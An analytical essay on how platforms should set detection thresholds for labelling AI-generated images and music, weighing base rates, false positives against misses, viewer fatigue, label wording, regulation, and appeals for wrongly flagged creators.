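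Even a small rise in belief in unlabelled pictures can matter, because many AI pictures have no label. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on a third of the deepfakes they identified. If labels lowered belief in that third by 0.091 and raised it in the rest by 0.019, average belief in deepfakes would fall by about 0.018, a fifth of the fall if all of them were labelled. If the platform labelled fewer than about 17% of them, average belief would rise. This is a rough calculation from one experiment in which half the AI pictures had labels. Using the figure for AI pictures alone would put the threshold nearer 11%.

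The experiment provides little evidence about false positives, since the researchers did not deliberately label any real photograph. They may have done so by accident with a picture of Greta Thunberg holding a sign with altered words. They acknowledge that the change might have been ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

### Telling viewers that labels can be wrong

A platform might hope to keep viewers' trust by admitting that its labels are sometimes wrong. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that would test this. Participants imagine a platform that labels AI content automatically, and half of them also read that the system can miss AI content and mislabel human work. Everyone then judges whether AI made each of four posts, how accurate and trustworthy it is, and whether they would share or check it.

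There are no results from people yet. The paper is about a tool that uses language models to simulate survey participants, so that researchers can find badly worded questions before recruiting anyone, and this survey was its test case. Six people, three in each half of the experiment, took a pilot version and commented on the questions. The simulated participants' answers cannot substitute for results from people, and Hazra and colleagues do not present them as a replacement.

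The closest evidence is Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, where a sentence or two of explanation removed the label's effect, but that explanation covered what the label meant, not its errors. An admission of error might lead people to treat a labelled photograph more fairly, but it might also give them an excuse to dismiss any label they disliked.

### How far the hospital comparison holds

Alarm fatigue depends on features of hospital work that social media mostly lacks, such as the duty to respond. A nurse has to decide what to do about each alarm, and researchers can time how long she takes. A viewer can only believe a labeled post a little less, so fatigue would appear as labels changing beliefs less and less, which is much harder to observe than a nurse's slow response.

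Of the three explanations of alarm fatigue (distrust, dulling and lack of time), lack of time applies least to viewers. Nurses who are short of time have a good reason to ignore less important alarms, because responding means a walk and an interruption to their work, whereas heeding a label takes perhaps a second. People who scroll quickly may overlook labels altogether, but that would happen on the first day as much as after a year. Some of Höltervennhoff's focus-group participants had never heard of AI labels, even though platforms were already using them.

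Nurses usually find out whether an alarm was false because they go to the patient or look at the monitor, so they can learn that one child's alarms matter more than another's. Viewers rarely find out whether a label was wrong, and the answers about wrong labels show that their suspicions have little to do with the real number of errors. Viewers can still come to distrust labels after a publicised mistake or, since many of them also post, a wrong label on their own work. Even with a low false-positive rate, a fair number of regular posters will have their work wrongly labelled in a year. They will know for certain that the system makes mistakes, and they can tell their friends.

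Viewers also usually have less at stake than nurses. The Philadelphia nurses kept responding quickly to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, presumably because ignoring one could have killed a child. Most viewers lose nothing by ignoring a label on a celebrity picture, though people about to send money to a stranger or share a shocking story could. Without a strong reason to stay alert, viewers might give up on labels more easily than nurses do on alarms. But they also have little reason to deliberately ignore labels, since following them takes no effort.

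A wrong AI label does the viewer almost no harm, but the creator of the content loses credibility and possibly an audience. In a hospital, by contrast, staff lose time to needless alarms, and their complaints give managers a reason to change the settings. Half of the focus-group participants said they would view a picture more negatively if it had an AI label. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the label reduced willingness to share human-written headlines by 3.6 percentage points. Some studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that AI labels can reduce engagement, although LeeYouk cites one in which reported engagement did not change significantly.

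The harm may also fall more on some creators than on others. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes that research on Twitter found warning labels that were wrong, missing, or inconsistent between languages and types of content.

A false positive hurts a photographer only to the extent that viewers believe it. If viewers tired of labels and stopped heeding them, mislabeled photographers would suffer less, but people who post deepfakes would benefit. A platform that studied only viewers could therefore see them heeding its labels and conclude that the labels were working well, just when its mistakes were doing the most damage to creators.

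Nuisance labels do not fit the comparison with nurses' alarms well either, because the harm may go beyond wasted time. If people assume full automation for labeled pictures, as they do for labeled headlines, a label for trivial AI use may give them a false belief.

Dulling is the part of alarm fatigue most likely to carry over to AI labels, because it requires only repetition. People paid less attention to accurate security warnings within a week, and AI labels are less intrusive than those warnings. Distrust probably carries over in a weaker form and depends on publicised mistakes and personal experience rather than on the share of labels that are wrong. Viewers may also learn to respond selectively, as nurses do, though no experiment described here has tested this. They might believe a label on a dramatic picture from an unknown account but dismiss one on a friend's holiday photograph.

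### What one session cannot show

Each AI-label experiment described here took place in a single sitting. Participants typically needed about ten minutes for Höltervennhoff's 24 posts or Pawelczyk's 12, and about six for Altay and Gilardi's 16 headlines. Wang's participants read one article. Even if people grow tired of labels, they are unlikely to do so in that time. Studies measured the declines in people's responses to security warnings and doctors' responses to computer alerts over days to months.

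These experiments also made people pay attention in a way that social media does not. Höltervennhoff's participants first read that the platform used labels, and they could not scroll past the posts, which stayed in view while they answered questions. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, as did Altay and Gilardi, and Pawelczyk and colleagues. Excluding them is sensible when testing how labels affect people who read them, but it removes some of the people most likely to overlook a label in an ordinary feed. The results therefore probably overstate how much labels affect everyday viewers, even before any fatigue sets in.

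Comparing groups' average answers also hides changes over time. In Höltervennhoff's experiment the posts appeared in random order, so a label that influenced people strongly on the third post and hardly at all on the twentieth would produce the same average as one with a steady, moderate influence. The researchers could look for such a trend, but their data would show it over only a few minutes. They call for studies of how trust develops with repeated exposure.

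Repeating the survey a year later would not settle the matter either, because viewers' opinions of AI also change. Altay and Gilardi point out that labels may lose their effect if AI writing becomes normal, or gain strength if people come to associate it with deception. Wang and colleagues found that the label reduced perceived accuracy less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Greater familiarity with AI could therefore weaken labels even if every label were correct and nobody were tired of them. To separate these causes, a platform would have to randomly assign users to feeds with different numbers of labels and different shares of wrong ones for several months, then compare their responses to the same labelled posts.

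## Setting the threshold and correcting mistakes

A platform has to set its threshold before anyone knows how viewers will respond to months of labels. It can still choose sensibly if it has measured its detector's error rates, has a rough idea of what share of its content is AI-generated, and is willing to state how bad each kind of error is.

### Weighing the two errors

Labelling a person's post as AI-made and leaving an AI-made post unlabelled both do harm. The platform should therefore label a post when the probability that AI made it, multiplied by the harm from a miss, is greater than the probability that a person made it, multiplied by the harm from a false positive.

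To find those probabilities, the platform needs the likelihood ratio of the post's score, which is how many times more common that score is among AI-generated posts than among human-made ones. If p is the base rate, the odds that AI made the post are the likelihood ratio multiplied by p/(1 − p). Putting this into the comparison of costs gives the standard rule, which is to label a post when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)

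In a feed where 2% of posts are AI-generated, the first factor is 0.98/0.02, or 49. If the two errors are equally serious, a post should get a label only if its score is at least 49 times as common among AI-generated posts as among human-made ones. For the detector whose scores follow bell curves averaging 0 for human-made posts and 2.5 for AI-generated ones (d′ = 2.5), this likelihood ratio at a score s is e^(2.5s − 3.125), which reaches 49 at a score of 2.81. The table gives the threshold and the number of labels per million posts for three judgements of how serious one error is relative to the other.

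| Judgement | Threshold | False-positive rate | Hit rate | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Wrong-label share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive ten times costlier | 3.73 | 0.01% | 11% | 2,200 | 95 | 4% |
| Equal costs | 2.81 | 0.25% | 38% | 7,600 | 2,450 | 24% |
| Miss ten times costlier | 1.89 | 3% | 73% | 14,600 | 29,100 | 67% |

A platform that considers missed AI content and wrong labels equally bad would do better to catch only 38% of AI content than to loosen its threshold to a false-positive rate of 1%. Loosening it would add about 3,800 correct labels and 7,300 wrong ones.

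The rule for labeling a post, expressed as a probability, is the same as the rule for acting on an alarm. If a false positive and a miss are equally harmful, the platform should label a post that is more than 50% likely to be AI-generated. The threshold rises to 91% if a false positive is ten times as harmful as a miss, and falls to 9% if a miss is ten times as harmful as a false positive. The platform can use the percentage a detector displays only if the detector's makers calibrated it for the share of the platform's posts that are AI-generated.

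The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold somebody else chose how they weigh the two kinds of error. With this detector and base rate, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is the best choice for a platform that considers a false positive twice as bad as a miss. A rate of 1% implies that a miss is more than three times as bad as a false positive, and a rate of 5% that it is 18 times as bad. A platform that calls wrong labels its chief concern while running at 1% has either misjudged its detector or cares more about misses than it claims.

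No platform can look up how much harm each kind of error does, and the harm varies from post to post. Missing a generated landscape does little harm, but missing a fake video of a candidate the day before an election may do a great deal. Mislabelling a real war photograph is also worse than mislabelling a real photograph of a sunset. It makes sense to set separate ratios for a few broad subjects, each with its own base rate.

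The strictest threshold in the table also assumes that the scores have no heavy tail, which only a test on real photographs can confirm.

### If viewers respond to the errors

The analysis so far assumes that each error does a fixed amount of harm, and that a correct label is just as useful however many others are wrong. If viewers discount unreliable labels, each wrong label also makes the correct ones less effective.

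Nobody has measured how viewers adjust over time, so this example is hypothetical. If viewers heeded labels in proportion to their reliability, as most students did with alarms in Bliss's experiment, and 54% of labels were correct, they would heed 54% of the correct labels and 54% of the wrong ones.

| False-positive rate | Correct labels per million posts | Share of labels that are correct | Correct labels heeded | Wrong labels heeded |
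|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16,100 | 25% | 4,000 | 12,100 |
| 1% | 11,400 | 54% | 6,100 | 5,300 |
| 0.5% | 9,400 | 66% | 6,200 | 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 5,600 | 85% | 4,700 | 800 |

The loosest threshold puts the most correct labels on posts, but viewers ignore three-quarters of them. With the strictest threshold, viewers heed most labels, but few posts are labeled. The number of correct labels that viewers heed is highest at a false-positive rate of about 0.65% and changes little between 0.5% and 1%. Because a 0.5% rate produces far fewer wrong labels, a platform has little reason to prefer 1%.

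Wrong labels also do harm when viewers believe them. If each believed wrong label cancels out one correct label that viewers heed, the best false-positive rate falls to about 0.17%, a little stricter than the 0.25% the cost rule gives for equal costs.

The answer changes if viewers heed a constant share of labels, however many are wrong. Loosening the threshold then always adds correct labels that people heed, so a platform that counted only those would label almost everything. Only the harm from wrong labels limits how far the threshold should be loosened, so the cost rule applies again. The best threshold is the same whether viewers heed every label or one in ten, because that share scales the harm of wrong labels and the benefit of correct ones equally.

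The assumption that people heed labels at a constant rate is probably closer to the truth in the short run. Höltervennhoff's participants could hardly tell whether they had seen wrong labels, and those who had seen them still followed the labels. A platform therefore cannot rely on viewers' distrust to reveal that it is labelling too much, and creators will notice the problem first.

Some people also respond all or nothing, like the students who ignored nearly every unreliable alarm. If all viewers stopped heeding labels once fewer than half were correct, the best false-positive rate at a 2% base rate would be about 1.2%, where the detector catches 60% of AI content and half the labels are correct. But if the base rate were actually 1%, only a third of the labels would be correct, and nobody would heed any of them. A platform that suspects its viewers behave this way should set its false-positive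 rate well below the calculated best, because base rates are so hard to estimate.

### A fixed cap on false positives

A platform can instead cap the share of human-made posts it mislabels at, say, one in 1,000, and catch as much AI content as that allows. This threshold stays the same when the base rate of AI content changes, whereas one set by weighing the harm of each kind of error shifts. The table compares the two approaches for the same detector, treating both kinds of error as equally harmful.

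| AI-generated share of posts | Cost rule: false-positive rate | Cost rule: hit rate | Cost rule: wrong-label share | Cap of 0.1%: hit rate | Cap of 0.1%: wrong-label share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.01% | 11% | 30% | 28% | 64% |
| 2% | 0.25% | 38% | 24% | 28% | 15% |
| 25% | 4.6% | 79% | 15% | 28% | 1% |

Under the cost rule, a hand-painted picture posted in a community full of AI art has a 4.6% chance of being wrongly labelled. The same picture posted among local news photographs has a chance of about one in 10,000. The rule produces the fewest errors overall, but it puts some people at higher risk of a wrong label because of what others around them post. A cap gives everyone the same protection but misses far more AI content in the feed where it is most common.

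音乐先声's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), a Chinese article on musicians accused of using AI, cites figures from the French streaming service Deezer, where fully AI-generated songs made up more than half of new uploads at their peak in June 2026 but only 1% to 3% of streams. If half of songs are AI-generated and both kinds of error are equally bad, the rule would flag any song whose score is more common among AI songs than among human-made ones. With this detector, it would flag more than one in ten human-made songs.

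Almost nobody would defend that, and the platform can avoid it by weighing the harm of each error more carefully. An AI song that goes unlabelled misleads nobody if nobody plays it. If the harm of either error grows in proportion to the number of plays, and AI songs get 2% of the plays, the best threshold is the same as for a base rate of 2%, and the false-positive rate falls back to 0.25%. This calculation leaves out fraud. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI songs in 2025 were fraudulent, and missing a song with fraudulent streams costs other musicians money even if no person hears it.

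A cap is also easier to audit than the cost rule, because checking it takes only human-made items, not estimates of the base rate, the hit rate and the two costs. But a cap does not protect viewers. In the feed where 0.2% of posts are AI-generated, the platform keeps its promise to creators even though 64% of its labels are wrong, so it also needs to limit the share of labels that are wrong.

False positives harm creators, while misses harm viewers and the people shown in deepfakes. Neither does the platform much harm unless there is a scandal, so the platform should not settle the trade-off alone. The company that sells the detector has even less standing to settle it through a default setting. A regulator, or the platform after consulting creators and viewers, could reasonably set and publish the cap, and the platform's engineers could then apply the cost rule within it.

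*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (ocpl, 2026), from the Oxford China Policy Lab's newsletter, points out that China's mandatory standard specifies how labels must look and how to embed metadata, but not how accurately platforms must detect AI content. The article suggests aiming for a tolerable level of AI-enabled disinformation, which regulators would adjust through periodic campaigns. This target would limit only misses, the AI content that platforms fail to label. A campaign to reduce misses pushes platforms towards looser thresholds, so it also needs a limit on false positives.

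### Stricter thresholds for stricter penalties

Labelling a picture, reducing its reach and removing it do very different amounts of harm if the platform is wrong, so the cost rule gives each its own threshold. Suppose the platform considers wrongly labelling a post as bad as missing an AI-made one, but wrongly demoting a post ten times as bad. With the detector above and a base rate of 2%, it should label posts that score over 2.81 and demote only those over 3.73. It would then demote 95 human-made posts per million, compared with 2,450 if it demoted every post it labelled.

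Platforms seem to rely heavily on penalties. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to submit their moderation decisions to a public database, and Rijsbosch and colleagues examined Instagram's entries from January 2025 to September 2026. About 9% concerned content tagged as synthetic media, and Instagram removed or demoted the content in 99.97% of these cases. The database can't be searched for labelling decisions, so it is unclear how often Instagram chose a label instead. Many of the decisions may also have concerned harmful fakes that deserved removal.

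Instagram applies a milder penalty to whole accounts. Since 31 August 2026, it has not recommended profiles that feature an undeclared AI-generated person to people who do not follow them, according to WorkOS's *Instagram will now demote accounts that won't admit they aren't human* (2026). Declaring the AI-generated person does not reduce reach, and a successful appeal makes the profile eligible for recommendations again. WorkOS, which sells software for managing user accounts, argues that such a penalty is easier to reverse than a ban. That is true, but a real person whose heavily stylised feed is flagged still loses these recommendations until an appeal succeeds.

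### Asking for two signals

A platform can also require two signals to agree before it acts. Suppose two classifiers each have a false-positive rate of 1% and a hit rate of 57%, and their errors are independent. They will agree in flagging 0.01% of human-made posts and 32% of AI-generated ones. A single classifier with its threshold raised to reach the same false-positive rate would catch only 11% of AI-generated posts.

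Classifiers trained on similar data rarely make independent errors. Some music detectors react to traces left by neural audio compression, so a real recording that has been compressed this way can trigger two of them. Suppose two classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of human-made posts, and a fifth of the posts wrongly flagged by one are also flagged by the other. The joint false-positive rate is then 0.2%, twenty times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. A platform can measure the actual joint rate by running both classifiers on the same human-made items.

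Signals of different kinds, such as signed metadata and a pixel classifier, or metadata and an invisible watermark, are less likely to fail together. But requiring both metadata and a watermark for every label would be a mistake, because platforms and screenshots often strip the metadata. One valid signal can be enough for an informative label, with agreement between signals required only for demotion or removal. Even two signals that agree can't show whether an edit was trivial, because both may correctly record an edit that only removed a speck of dust.

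### What the European code asks of detectors

Companies that make generative AI have more guidance on detection than platforms do. In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), to help them meet the AI Act's marking duties. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Companies that sign it must generally put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on pictures, sound and video, and must offer a tool that detects these marks. If they comply, platforms will have two separate signals for many more files.

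The tool must have low error rates on varied samples, including content that the company's own system did not make. Companies should, as far as possible, test it on data they did not use in development. The code's glossary notes that false positives can damage trust in a marking technique, but the code does not set a maximum false positive rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own.

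Companies must also test whether someone could tamper with a mark to misrepresent where content came from. For example, a person who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could try to copy an AI watermark onto it. If that worked, a platform that treated every watermark as conclusive would wrongly label the photograph as AI-generated.

The code is much more cautious about classifiers, which it calls forensic detection. Its drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. A company may add a classifier to its tool for content that has lost its marks, but may show the results only to verified experts such as fact-checkers and researchers. The code does not govern the labels that platforms add to other people's posts, yet platforms have to rely on this same technique when a file carries no marks.

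### Saying what a label is based on

Under the same code, detection tools must indicate, where technically possible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark, forensic detection or something else. Labels could also include this information. "According to the file's metadata, an AI tool made this" and "Our software flagged this as likely AI-generated" deserve different amounts of trust, and a creator can dispute each with different evidence.

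Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labels on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, or their descriptions, can already show which signal triggered them. Instagram and TikTok also distinguish labels added by creators from those added by the platform. X discloses neither, and Instagram and YouTube show some of this information only after a tap or two.

LeeYouk built an experimental feed that keeps the uploader's account of how AI was used separate from the detector's findings. In early interviews with two creators and four viewers, one creator worried that people would see a plain AI label, assume AI had made the whole post, and scroll past. The other recalled the backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours. The viewers liked detailed results but doubted the detector, and three of them asked for evidence that it was credible. The designers therefore aimed to show the detector's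 measured error rates and known weaknesses alongside its results. The group was very small, but its complaints fit findings from larger experiments about people assuming full automation.

China's rules match a label's wording to the strength of the evidence. Article 6 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires platforms to first check a file's metadata for an AI mark. If they find a clear one, they must label the content as AI-generated. If they find none but the uploader declares AI use, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a metadata mark nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible AI mark or other traces of generation, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

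Giving an uploader's own admission weaker wording than metadata is odd, since few people would falsely claim to have used AI. Putting classifier findings in the weakest category makes more sense. But the grades describe the strength of the evidence without showing how much AI was used. A lightly retouched photograph could get the firmest wording if its metadata described it as generated, while an undeclared deepfake that had lost its metadata would be only "suspected".

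According to the newsletter ocpl, Chinese digital artists constantly struggle with platforms marking their work "may contain AI", and some livestream themselves drawing to prove that it is theirs. Writers on the platforms Rednote and Weibo complain of AI flags on text they wrote themselves by following popular templates. These complaints don't show how often false positives occur, but they suggest that even a hedged label comes across as an accusation. The newsletter also reports that false positives lead people to look for ways to avoid detection, and that those methods then make detectors worse at catching real AI content.

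Older evidence suggests that graded warnings can help. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers contained a signal. An automatic monitor alerted them by colour or synthetic speech, and the alert varied with how likely a signal was. The graded alerts helped people divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental load. Unlike viewers of a feed, these people had to act on every alert and could check it against the numbers.

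Graded labels would at least give viewers more information. With the example detector, a platform could label posts scoring above 3.73 "AI-generated" and those scoring between 2.81 and 3.73 "Suspected AI". Out of every million posts, 2,300 would get the first label, which would be right 96% of the time. Another 7,750 would get the second, which would be right 70% of the time. A single label for both groups would be right 76% of the time, and viewers could not tell which posts had the stronger evidence.

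A platform that hedges its labels may also be tempted to label more posts. Suppose the word "suspected" halves the harm of a wrong label. The cost rule then allows a lower threshold. If the two kinds of error were weighted equally to begin with, wrong labels rise from 2,450 to 5,600 per million posts, and total harm to creators increases even though each wrong label does half as much.

### When musicians are flagged

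In 2026 musicians began to have releases blocked because of AI detection. Independent artists reach Spotify, Apple Music and similar services through distributors, which now screen uploads for AI. TuneCore, one of these distributors, rejected an album by the Jamaican dancehall singer Papa Michigan because of a single track. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026), TuneCore told him that its reviewers had found "indicators suggesting the use of generative AI tools" trained on improperly licensed data.

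Michigan replied that the track was recorded entirely by humans in a studio and asked for a person to review it. He also posted footage of the studio and the musicians who had played on the track. In the end he released the album on 14 August without the song. The newspaper does not report the outcome of his appeal, but a favourable decision after that date would have come too late for the song to be on the album at its release.

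In April, TuneCore questioned an EP by the American metalcore band Zao, which had used the service for more than ten years. 音乐先声 reports that the band at first couldn't reach anyone at the company who could explain the decision, and then published its recording project to prove that it had made the music. That same month, TuneCore's parent company, Believe, announced that it would use detection to block music made with unlicensed AI models, even if AI had made only part of a song. Artists will find it hard to defend themselves against that rule, because the accusation concerns the training data of a tool they say they never used.

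Nobody has published a reliable false-positive rate for these distributors. Evon Mullings, who runs the Jamaica Music Society, told the Gleaner that wrong rejections were becoming more common. He said that heavy Auto-Tune and drum hits locked perfectly to the beat can make a human recording look machine-made. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, relays reports that detectors have wrongly flagged electronic music in particular, including tracks from the 1980s. Recordings that old cannot be AI-generated, so a distributor could use them to measure its error rate by genre.

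Musicians' denials cannot establish the false positive rate either. SubmitHub, which connects musicians with music curators, has its own AI detector. Interspace Music's *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Finds 31% of Artists Deny AI Use* reports that in July 2026, 31% of artists with a positive result denied using AI. Depending on how many of them were honest, anywhere from none to almost a third of the positive results were wrong. Many songs also mix human and generated parts, which the detector may flag but their makers may not count as using AI.

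King (2026) warns in *Human Enough?* that some companies also read the scores as verdicts. King's example is a song that a detector rates "93% human". If the detector's makers calibrated it on a test set that was half AI-generated, a song with this score has a 7% chance of being AI-generated when half of all songs are. When only 2% are, the chance is about 0.15%, or one in 650, and a distributor that held back such songs for scoring below 100% would nearly always be wrong. The same misreading can also let AI-generated songs through where they make up most uploads, because a high "human" score is weaker evidence there that a song is human-made.

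The best-known removals of the autumn are weaker evidence about detectors. After the record company Universal Music sued the distributor DistroKid in September over AI-generated and allegedly infringing songs, DistroKid took down some music. Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*, describes an aggressive purge that caught artists who say they did nothing wrong, while DistroKid says it removed a small number of recordings. 中央社's *真人寫的歌也被下架？* (2026), a company-sponsored column distributed by Taiwan's Central News Agency, cautions that there is no evidence that a detector mistook these songs for AI. One musician lost a song for allegedly sampling a track that he says came out two years after his own. The artists objected to losing their work without notice or a clear explanation, which would have been just as unfair if every removal had been correct.

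### What an appeal needs

Appeals fail if the creator does not know what to disprove. "Indicators" of AI could be a metadata entry, a watermark or the sound of the drums, and a project file can rebut only some of these. The platform should therefore state which signal it relied on and what it takes that signal to show. The European code offers a useful model by requiring that users of a detection tool be able to download a signed result. The result must include a fingerprint of the file, the identity of the tool and the time of the test. With this record, a creator and a reviewer can at least be sure they are arguing about the same file.

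Platforms should ask for evidence about the work itself. Ditto Music's *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?*, a help page from another distributor, asks for proof of how the music was made, along with long-running social media accounts, footage of live performances and press coverage. Established musicians have the last three but a teenager releasing a first song does not, and a long career does not prove that a particular track is free of AI. Mullings' list is fairer because it asks only for video of the recording, screenshots from the editing software and the separate audio tracks. Platforms should not treat a photographer's missing camera file as an admission of using AI.

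A person has to look at the evidence in each appeal, so a platform's threshold is too low if it leads to more appeals than the staff can review. Rednote receives over nine million posts a day. If people made nearly all of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 9,000 wrong labels daily. If one affected creator in five appealed and each case took ten minutes, the reviews would take 300 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 40 people. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they would take about 400 people.

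According to WorkOS, EU law already requires large platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision that restricts the visibility of their content. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform must reverse unfounded decisions without undue delay. The rule may not cover labels that leave a post's reach unchanged, since they don't clearly restrict its visibility.

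"Without undue delay" is also a vague deadline for a news photograph that most people will see on its first day, or for an album with a release date. The time limit should match how long the work has to find its audience. A platform could promise to decide appeals within a day for news, and before the planned release for music submitted reasonably early. When its only evidence is a classifier score, it could also wait until the appeal ends before reducing the work's reach. Some people would use the delay to spread deepfakes, so the platform would need an exception for content that could do serious harm within hours.

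A successful appeal should undo everything the label caused. A platform can restore recommendations and clear the account's record, and it should store a fingerprint of the file so that uploading it again does not trigger the same error. Downloaded copies are harder to correct. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok consistently writes its own AI labels into the files people download, as ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials. Chinese platforms must also record AI labels in a file's metadata, even when they only suspect that the content is AI-generated. If someone saves a mislabelled photograph and posts it elsewhere, another platform may read the mark and label the photograph again, this time with what looks like solid evidence.

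In music, AI flags spread from one company to another. artist.tools' *Understanding the 'Possibly AI' Badge* explains that the badge on this service for musicians repeats what Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer and others have recorded about a track, without analyzing the audio. A mistaken badge should eventually clear, but only if the streaming service corrects its own record. Volunteers who track AI music may not hear of the correction. One of them told 404 Media, in *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In*, that false positives are "not ideal" but are going to happen.

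A good appeals process reduces the harm from each mistake it corrects, but this justifies only a slightly looser threshold. If a tenth of wrong labels end in a successful appeal, as in the earlier example, the average harm from a false positive would fall by only 10%, even if every successful appeal undid all the harm. In the example where both kinds of error do equal harm, the best false-positive rate would then rise from 0.25% to about 0.28%.
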